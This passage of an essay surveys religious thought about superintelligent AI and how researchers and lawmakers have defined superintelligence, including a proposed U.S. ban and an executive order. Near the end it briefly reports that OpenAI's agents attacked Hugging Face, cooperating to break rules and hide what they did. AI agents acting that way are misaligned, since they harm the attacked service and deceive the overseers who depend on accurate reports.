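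Singler used the tweets to answer a question the religion scholar Randall Reed had asked about godlike AI: how do you move a god? The users' answers included having money, being lucky, praying, being virtuous and selling your soul. Most of these are familiar from older religions. Singler thinks even such jokes can matter, because a new religious movement can gain legitimacy when more people talk about it.

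She doesn't claim that the phrase is common or that its use is growing, and we can't tell from the tweets how many of the people who wrote them believed in an algorithm with intentions, since people also thank their lucky stars without believing in astrology. Religious words also come naturally to someone in the Lyft driver's position. Like a farmer waiting for rain, a driver depends on something important that nobody explains or lets them control. But the program that assigns rides is not a superintelligence, and people can call it a god without thinking it is superintelligent.

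Scholars also disagree about whether technology makes societies less religious. A common view is that AI has filled a space left by God. Singler is wary of this view because it assumes that religion declined and that people are religious only because they need something. Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, interpreted Singler's article as arguing that religious language about AI disproves the idea of a disenchanted world. The tweets are weak evidence for that, since religious words can outlast belief, as when atheists say "goodbye", which comes from "God be with you".

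Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* makes a broader comparison and uses Way of the Future as an example. Way of the Future is the easiest example to find because Levandowski told the American tax authorities that it was a church, a claim most AI developers have not made about their own organisations.

### The Vatican on intelligence and idols

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a long note written by two Vatican departments and approved by Pope Francis, mentions superintelligence only briefly, as something that some people hope for and others fear. Its main objection is to the word "intelligence".

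AI researchers usually judge a system by its responses, however it produces them. In Catholic teaching, intelligence belongs to the whole person. Following Aquinas, the Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* distinguishes *ratio*, reasoning step by step, from *intellectus*, grasping a truth directly. It also says that human understanding depends on having a body, on relationships and on an openness to truth and goodness. It argues that a person can learn from an illness or a sunset in a way that a device working only with data cannot.

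Bostrom's definition is about performance, so the Vatican could accept that a machine met it and still deny that the machine could think. In a footnote to its document on AI, the Vatican writes that even an AGI that seemed truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". In the main text, it writes that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment. A better machine might make the claim about moral discernment out of date, but no performance could disprove the claim in the footnote, because it is about what thinking is. Even a system that did not really think could be dangerous, for example by designing a virus.

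The note also warns that if we treat minds as collections of functions, we'll start to value each other by the work we can do. It maintains that an unconscious person or a sick old person has the same dignity as anyone else, because God created every human in his image. This warning matters more for superintelligence than for earlier machines, because someone who thinks that worth comes from ability would have to conclude that a superintelligence was worth more than any person.

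*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, says that some people turn to AI for the meaning that only God can give. It says AI may be a more tempting idol than those mocked in Psalm 115, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak, or seems to. It argues that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, since people make AI and train it on their own work.

This directly answers Levandowski, but it hardly applies to an engineer who wants a machine to cure cancer and has no wish to pray to it. The claim that AI is only "a pale reflection of humanity" is also questionable, because AlphaZero became better at chess than any human without studying human games.

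### Leo XIV

Francis died in April 2025, and his successor, Leo XIV, has made AI one of his main subjects. He signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on industrial workers. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the speakers at its launch (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). Leo XIV accepted Olah's invitation to "walk together" (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026).

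Leo called for a slowdown in the encyclical, but he does not oppose technology in general. In 2025 he had told Catholic technologists that innovation could be a way to take part in God's creation. His complaint is partly about how people treat each other. He warned that we now judge people by their efficiency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*).

Pope Leo has also taken the fear of uncontrolled AI more seriously than *Antiqua et Nova* did. *Antiqua et Nova* said that the threat to human survival deserved attention, but that misuse by malicious people was more pressing. In September 2026, after President Trump had called worries about rogue AI a hoax, a reporter asked Leo about the danger. Leo replied that the experts' concerns were not "fake news", and added that he was not in panic mode and slept at night (Associated Press, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety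 concerns not 'fake news'*).

A month later Leo met AI researchers at the Vatican. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that the leading companies were trying to build superhuman machines that the companies themselves admitted could well kill everyone (quoted in 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*). Leo's speech was more about responsibility. He argued that legal personhood for AI would leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity" (quoted in *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter that openly supports him).

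That argument doesn't depend on whether machines have feelings. If a company could blame its chatbot for a death, the victim's family might have nobody to sue. But giving machines legal rights doesn't have to shield their owners from liability. Many countries protect dogs from cruelty and still make the owner pay when a dog bites someone. Leo also wrote in the encyclical that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain, which is probably true of today's systems but may be harder to defend for future ones.

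### Jewish and Buddhist writers

Jewish writers have discussed artificial people for well over a thousand years, and the golem that Wiener wrote about comes from this tradition. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Rabbi Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, and tells him to return to dust. The passage does not condemn Rava for making the man, and it includes Rava's claim that righteous people could create a world if they wished.

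In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether a golem could count toward the ten men required for public prayer. He decided that it could not, because Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed the golem that did not answer him if it had been of any use. Chatbots would now pass Rabbi Zeira's test of speech, so anyone who wants to exclude them from a community needs a different reason.

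The Orthodox Jewish philosopher Joseph Soloveitchik gave technology a religious purpose in *The Lonely Man of Faith* (1965). He found a different type of person in each of the two accounts of human creation in Genesis. The first Adam is told to fill the earth and subdue it. He resembles God by being creative, and he gains dignity by mastering nature. The second Adam is lonely and looks for God and companionship. Soloveitchik thought God wants people to be both.

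On this view, building powerful machines can be part of a religious duty, as long as people don't think it is the whole of life. Soloveitchik wasn't writing about superintelligence, but superintelligence would create a problem for his first Adam. If dignity comes from mastering nature, and a machine does nearly all the mastering, it is unclear how much dignity is left for people.

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a professor of Jewish studies, is much more hostile. In a passage that Singler quotes, she argues that transhumanists expect humanity to reach perfection by carrying out "its own collective death, its own suicide". Her criticism fits people who welcome machine successors, such as Sutton, but it is unfair to those who mainly want people to live longer.

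Most Buddhists do not believe in a creator God, so they have less reason to worry that engineers are taking his place. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), the Buddhist scholar Thomas Doctor, the biologist Michael Levin and their colleagues connect intelligence with care, by which they mean concern for relieving stress. A simple creature cares only about its immediate surroundings, while a person can care about strangers and future generations. The paper proposes the bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist vow to seek awakening for the sake of all living beings, as a design principle for AI.

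This conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because a mind could not become vastly more intelligent in their sense without caring about more beings. But the definition can't make a machine safe, because a paperclip maximiser that cared about nobody could still turn the world into paperclips, even if it would not count as very intelligent by this definition. The proposal is more useful as advice to engineers, who could test whether training a system to care about more beings also makes it better at solving problems.

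### Believers who want to build

Some people support building superintelligence for religious reasons. Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association believe that Christ calls people to work against illness and death, and see technology as one way to do so. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association can also draw on the teaching, well known in their church, that people may become like God.

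Lincoln Cannon, one of the Mormon group's founders, turned this hope into what he calls the New God Argument. A simplified version of one part runs:

1. Suppose our descendants become powerful enough to create many worlds like ours, and do so.
2. Created worlds would then probably greatly outnumber worlds that nobody created.
3. So our own world is probably a created one too.
4. So anyone who trusts that humanity has this future should also trust that a similar civilisation created us.

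The argument resembles Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. Its first step is its weak point, since powerful descendants might have no interest in making worlds with diseases and wars. The creator in its conclusion also differs from what most Christians mean by God, because a civilisation that created our world would itself have needed a world to live in, and it could be careless or cruel. Cannon argues separately that it would be compassionate.

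Giulio Prisco, who is also involved with the Mormon group, describes two possible gods in *Tales of the Turing Church* (2018), which Singler discusses. The first develops inside the universe as intelligent life gains mastery of space and time. The other, which he calls the "Sysop" (short for systems operator), runs our universe as a simulation. Prisco hopes that our descendants will resurrect the dead, much as Tipler did. He suggests using existing religions as "viral vectors" for new ideas.

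Other futurists reject the comparison with God. Mitchell Howe wrote that an AI Sysop would want no worship and would take orders from mortals, so calling it a god would require a very unusual idea of God. His description holds only if people have solved the problem of control, because otherwise the Sysop might not take orders from anyone.

### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, uses Christian prophecy to argue against people who want to stop AI. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom some Christians expect to rule the world before it ends. In recordings obtained by newspapers, Thiel said that people in earlier centuries might have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but that today it would be someone who wants to stop all science. He named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner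 Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

Thiel argued, roughly, that fear of nuclear war, climate change or AI could persuade people to accept a world government in exchange for "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters. In his view, a government strong enough to stop dangerous technology everywhere would be a tyranny that nobody could escape. He has repeated the warning since. Letters from Leo reports that he gave more lectures in Nashville in 2026 and called the pope a "useful idiot" for the Chinese Communist Party.

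A tyrant might well exploit people's fear of a catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that people who warn of one want a tyranny, or that the catastrophe is unlikely.

Other Christians read the same prophecies as a warning against worshipping AI, whereas Thiel reads them as a warning against stopping it. In the Book of Revelation, people must worship a speaking image of a beast, and *Antiqua et Nova* cites this verse in its warning about making an idol of AI. Quoting more of the Bible is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because each side can decide which modern person or machine a verse refers to.

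### Which criticisms need God

Some of these arguments depend on God's existence. *Antiqua et Nova* claims that only communion with God can satisfy the longing for meaning, which an atheist has no reason to accept. An atheist also has no reason to accept that worshipping a machine is wrong because worship belongs to God.

But part of the warning about idols doesn't depend on belief in God. The theological ethicist Michael Morelli, whom Singler quotes, compared technologies such as chatbots to the altar to an unknown god that Paul found in Athens. Morelli wants people to ask who is behind the altar. An atheist can ask the same about a chatbot, and the answer will usually be a company with interests of its own. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld compares AI to Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which causes a flood by doing exactly what he told it to. Her comparison, like Wiener's with the monkey's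 paw, also makes sense without belief in God.

The Vatican's defence of human dignity has a close secular equivalent. In most legal systems, killing a patient in a coma is murder, just as killing a surgeon is, and lawyers can explain why without appealing to religion. The religious and secular versions could lead to different conclusions about machines. Someone who thinks dignity comes from being made in God's image can limit it to humans, while someone who bases it on the ability to suffer would have to extend it to a machine that suffered, and might not extend it to an early embryo, although the Vatican does.

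Secular people can share Thiel's fear of a world government without believing in the Antichrist. The seriousness of the danger depends on what powers a regulator would have. It would need much less power to inspect the few data centres large enough to train the most powerful systems than to read everyone's email. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports Leo's call for international institutions to put ethical principles for AI into practice. In the same speech, he asked for independent oversight and ways to challenge decisions about AI. If people could also challenge the regulator's decisions in court, the regulator would be much harder to turn into the tyranny Thiel describes.

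## 2019 to 2026: definitions applied to existing systems and written into law

Before a regulator can inspect or ban a superintelligence, someone has to decide which systems count as one. This problem was hypothetical when Bostrom wrote his definitions, because no machine came close to meeting them. From 2019 onwards, researchers adapted the definitions to the machines that engineers were building. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners and American politicians added their own definitions, including one in a bill that would imprison some offenders for up to 20 years.

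### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler doubted that superhuman ability had to belong to a single mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how companies produced AI at the time. They built programs, such as image classifiers and translation programs, that each did a limited job and then stopped. Drexler called these programs "services" and thought companies could keep adding them until they covered everything people wanted done, including the development of further services.

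In his model, a drug company might use one program to predict the shapes of proteins, another to propose molecules, a third to look for side effects and a fourth to draft a clinical trial plan. Each could be far better at its own job than any chemist or doctor. None would plan beyond its task, and people would decide what to do at each stage.

This model also changes what recursive self-improvement means. Good imagined a machine that designs its successor, whereas Drexler imagined programs that speed up AI research, as faster computers already do, so that AI as a whole improves without any program rewriting itself. He also complained that the standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. A surgeon keeps learning during every operation, but engineers can stop training a program and use it unchanged for years, and such a program could outperform every surgeon without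 learning anything from the operations it performs.

Many customers would rather have one capable assistant than manage many separate tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued that systems that act for themselves would be more useful than tools and would outcompete them. Events since then give some support to both Branwen and Drexler. One model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, instead of a separate service doing each, and companies sell such models as agents that work towards a goal for hours. But companies still mostly train a model first and then run many copies of it without further training, which fits Drexler's description.

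If Drexler is right, it may be hard to say where a superintelligence is. A company might own 10,000 narrow programs, each better than any human at one thing and useless at everything else. Together they could meet Bostrom's definition if the collection counts as a mind. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Lawmakers have to decide whether such a collection counts as one system, because a developer could try to escape a ban on one large system by dividing it into many small ones.

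### Five levels of performance

Morris and colleagues rated each system as a whole. Their 2023 grid has five levels of performance above "No AI", with separate columns for narrow and general systems. The percentiles in the grid compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
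| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

People can disagree even about where systems belong in the narrow column. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, is only at the virtuoso level in this grid, but Genewein and colleagues cite it as an example of a program that is superhuman in a single domain. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one in 2016, and whether that made it better than every human depends on how much the one loss counts.

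General systems are harder to classify because their level varies by task. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots as competent at short essays and simple programming, but only emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. They rated the chatbots as emerging overall because that was their level on most tasks. Three years later, mathematics is one of the leading models' strongest subjects. Their abilities are still uneven, but their strengths have changed, so a list of things that AI can't do goes out of date quickly.

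The highest level requires only that a machine outperform every individual, so it would include both a program slightly better than the best human at everything and one a thousand times better. It also doesn't compare machines with groups. Large teams regularly design airliners, which no single person could do, and a machine could outperform each member of such a team without being able to replace the team.

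### DeepMind's bar and the rising human baseline

Genewein and colleagues closed both gaps by setting the bar at tens of thousands of coordinated experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. A group of 20,000 experts would do 200,000 person-years of work in that time, which the machine would have to surpass in perhaps a single year. The experts may also organize themselves however suits the problem, so if one gifted person would outdo any committee, the machine has to beat that person.

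Genewein and colleagues set the threshold this high so that they would not have to distinguish individuals from groups, a distinction that matters less for programs than for people. If a machine matched one good expert, thousands of copies could work as soon as someone paid for the computers to run them. They think a system that only equalled human experts in every field would also be a kind of superintelligence, since nobody is an expert in everything, but it would not meet their threshold.

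A comparison between AI and humans must limit the tools the humans can use. In chess, for example, an amateur using Stockfish on a phone can beat the world champion playing unaided. If the humans in the comparison can use the engine too, no engine can be better than humans at chess, because people can copy its moves.

Fixing a date stops the baseline from moving, but it can make the machine look more capable than it is. Sequencing a human genome cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2010 and costs a few hundred today. If the machine may order sequencing at today's price and the experts may not, part of its lead comes from the sequencing equipment. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same laboratory and deny the experts only the AI.

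Nobody could hold this contest, because it would require thousands of experts without any knowledge gained since 2010, but there are rough substitutes in the history of research. By 2010, biologists had spent decades trying to predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. AlphaFold later did this far better than any of the methods they had then. It arguably meets DeepMind's standard in this domain, although it learned from structures that biologists had determined in laboratories, many of them after 2010.

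Genewein and colleagues also considered an alternative that needs no cut-off date. Under their "human obsolescence" definition, a system is a superintelligence if it does about as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. If the people score 100 on a problem, a machine scores 150 and the two together score 180, the machine is better than the people but hasn't made them obsolete, because their help adds 30 points. A later machine that scores 1,000 alone and 1,001 with their help has made them obsolete.

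Chess has probably reached this point. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. But a human partner now adds little or nothing to a strong engine.

In other fields the result depends on how well people use the machine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 doctors written descriptions of patients to diagnose. Compared with doctors who couldn't consult GPT-4, doctors who could scored two percentage points higher, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. The doctors apparently ignored some good advice. Better-trained doctors might have caught GPT-4's mistakes and kept its correct answers, so a test of human obsolescence would have to use people who know when to defer to the machine.

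The authors preferred their 2010 bar for two reasons. The alternative may be much harder to meet, since people might remain useful to machines far above the human level. Its name is also misleading, because people would still have to decide which results they wanted. For example, even if a machine could design a city without help, the residents would still have to say whether they preferred green space or parking.

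### What leading systems can and can't do

Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. In one of their recent examples, AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In another, AI found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs. The computing for much of this work is very expensive. Most definitions of superintelligence ignore that cost, although it would matter to an employer choosing between a machine and an expert.

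GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a useful test case because its results are strong but hard to combine into an overall judgement. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, and that Epoch declared the set could no longer separate the best models. The problems come from several branches of mathematics, so probably no single mathematician could match that score. But they all have definite answers, so they are a poor test of whether a model can choose worthwhile questions.

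GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness, the software around a model that passes it information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The test consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve every game. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for Astra on the same day. It scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness that is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that has features OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model during a long game.

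The standard harness is better for comparing models because it prevents companies from raising their scores through clever note-keeping. The other harness better shows what a customer could get the model to do. Similarly, a chess player who can't remember long variations would do better with a notebook, and spectators could argue about whether the player or the notebook deserved the credit. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI based on either score.

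In March 2026 no leading model had scored as much as 1 per cent on this test. Within six months, the test results no longer supported the claim that AI could not learn unfamiliar tasks.

AI systems have done less well at research without a clear endpoint. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model older than Astra, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Astra might do better, but two cases are enough to show that a system can complete every technical step of a project and still produce work that experts won't accept, which a mathematics score would not reveal.

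### From a public statement to a criminal law

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signatories wanted governments to ban the development of superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this demand and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters.

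"All humans" could mean each person separately, as in the 2023 grid, or humanity working together, as in DeepMind's bar. The signatories didn't have to choose, because an open letter carries no penalties and people can support a ban without agreeing exactly what it covers.

Lawmakers can also leave the definition's boundary vague if they only want officials to study the subject. Senator Josh Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and assess whether they might reach superintelligence. The department would also draw up options for preventing or managing it, which could include nationalisation. If officials started a little too early, the main harm would be some unnecessary testing.

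A ban with prison sentences needs a sharper border. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, and Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September. Their descriptions of what it would ban changed in those three weeks:

- In the summary they released before introducing it, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.
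- The press release of 3 September, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, has systems that "surpass human intelligence".
- On 23 September the sponsors described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

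All three also include systems powerful enough to disempower humanity or overthrow governments.

Another U.S. Senate bill, S. 2604, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". A "broad range" of tasks may be fewer than most tasks, so the ban described in the first summary could cover some systems that fall short of AGI under S. 2604. The September 23 wording is narrower because a machine that only equals people no longer qualifies. But it is still much broader than Bostrom's definition, which uses "greatly exceeds" and "virtually all".

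The phrase about easy modification covers changes to a model's harness, the software around it. If a developer can raise a model's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent by changing the harness, the model is easy to modify in this sense, and a regulator applying the phrase should use the higher score. The September 23 description doesn't include the phrase. Without something like it, a company could have its model tested with a poor harness and sell it with a good one.

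The part about power works differently, because a machine doesn't have to be generally intelligent to be dangerous. A program that could only design an unstoppable virus would be as narrow as Stockfish, but it might count as "artificial superintelligence" under the bill if it could also carry out the attack. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that a system would have to be able to both plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Banning such systems is reasonable, but calling them superintelligence gives the word a second meaning, which courts would have to distinguish from the first.

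It would also be hard to prove before the disaster. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders's announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack shows that agents can cooperate to break rules and hide what they did. Overthrowing a government would be much harder, and nobody knows how to measure how close agents are to being able to do it.

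The bill would avoid some of these problems by also regulating systems according to the computing used to train them. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version, H.R. 10538, treats a system as "advanced" if its developers used at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. Developers would have to stop training, modifying or fine-tuning such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. The European Union uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

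Computing is an imperfect measure of ability, though. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, developers could match a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2026 with about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> in 2029, well below the limit. The head of the new department would adjust the limit every year, and would have to lower it by about two thirds each time to keep covering equally capable models. Eventually it might be low enough to cover ordinary university research.

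The bill would not automatically make existing chatbots illegal, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It was still in committee in early November, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Congress with Republican majorities. Some employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. If it advanced, its opponents would probably attack the definition as too vague, since American courts can strike down criminal laws when an ordinary person can't tell what they forbid.

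### An order that renames AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence". The full text, which Hindustan Times printed, gives the new term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence.

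That 2020 statute covers machine-based systems that pursue goals set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Stockfish pursues a goal set by people and recommends moves on a virtual board, so it almost certainly counts as a Super Intelligence under the federal government's definition, and a program that suggests films probably does too.

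The order's introduction describes frontier systems that let people achieve "what was previously impossible" and presents them as the beginning of a new era. That description fits poorly with a definition that includes chess programs. Trump had explained the name to the United Nations a week earlier by saying that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", Common Dreams reports. He was choosing a more attractive name rather than claiming that machines had passed a threshold.

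For now the order changes little outside government. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private parties and has no penalties. But it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities in the order's introduction. Neither the adviser nor the president has to publish the proposal, and there seems to be no public version yet. In late November Trump was still arguing about the name. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports his claim that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term compulsory, though he didn't say for whom.

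If Congress adopted a new definition of artificial intelligence, it could change which systems existing laws cover. Suppose a law requires agencies to check for errors in any artificial intelligence they use. If the new definition covered only frontier systems, agencies might no longer have to check a simple program that sorts benefit claims. Arnold & Porter warn that a broader definition could bring more products under existing laws.

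The renaming has already made public discussion harder to follow. On the day Trump signed the order, he and six technology companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which concerns controls and audits for frontier models. Sanders and Casar want to ban "artificial superintelligence", and someone who knows the word only from federal websites could reasonably think the two want to ban all AI. The 2025 statement's signatories would lift their prohibition only with strong public support, which is hard to measure by polling if many respondents think "superintelligence" includes ordinary software such as spam filters.

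### The definitions applied

The table applies each definition to Stockfish, to GPT-6 Astra and to an imaginary system that only just meets DeepMind's threshold. It includes Bostrom's 2014 definition for comparison. The verdicts for the bill are based only on the part of its definition about ability, not the part about power.

| Definition | Stockfish | GPT-6 Astra | System at DeepMind's bar |
|---|---|---|---|
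| Bostrom, 2014: greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | No, it only plays chess | No, it has too many gaps | Yes |
| Drexler, 2019: superhuman services that together cover all tasks | No, it is one service | No, it doesn't cover enough | Yes, whether it is one program or many |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023: better than every human at a wide range of tasks | No, superhuman but narrow | Probably not, but it depends on the tasks and the harness | Yes |
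| Genewein and colleagues, 2026: better than large teams of experts at virtually everything | No | No | Yes, by definition |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026: human help adds nothing | No, or only in chess | No, experts still need to correct research by such models | Indeterminate, since people might still add something |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025: significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | No | Yes |
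| Sanders and Casar, before introduction: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | No | Indeterminate, but probably yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September: exceeds humans across most domains | No | Indeterminate | Yes |
| Executive Order 14434: any artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The outer columns are easy to fill in because one system is superhuman in a single domain and the other in nearly all domains. Astra is in between, and under some definitions, two people who agreed on all its test results could still disagree about whether it qualifies.

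Whether a model exceeds human performance "across most domains" depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose a model is tested in ten domains. It beats the best human experts in four, beats a typical adult but not the experts in another four, and loses to a typical adult in the last two. It exceeds human performance in most domains if "human" means a typical adult, whom it beats in eight, but not if "human" means the best experts, whom it beats in only four. More testing can't settle the question, because the wording doesn't specify the comparison.

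Now suppose a better harness lifts the model above the experts in two of the middle four domains. It then beats them in six domains instead of four, so it exceeds human performance in most domains on either reading and becomes an illegal superintelligence without being retrained. Under the 2025 statement, the model isn't a superintelligence before or after the change, because it loses to a typical adult in two of the ten domains and so doesn't outperform all humans at essentially everything. Stricter definitions are therefore easier to apply to today's jagged systems, but they would also let developers build much more capable systems before a ban took effect.

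Lawmakers could remove much of the uncertainty by naming the domains, the human comparison group and the harness. But a company could then stay within the law by building a system that was superhuman at programming, persuasion and AI research, and deliberately bad at enough of the other listed domains, such as poetry and cooking.
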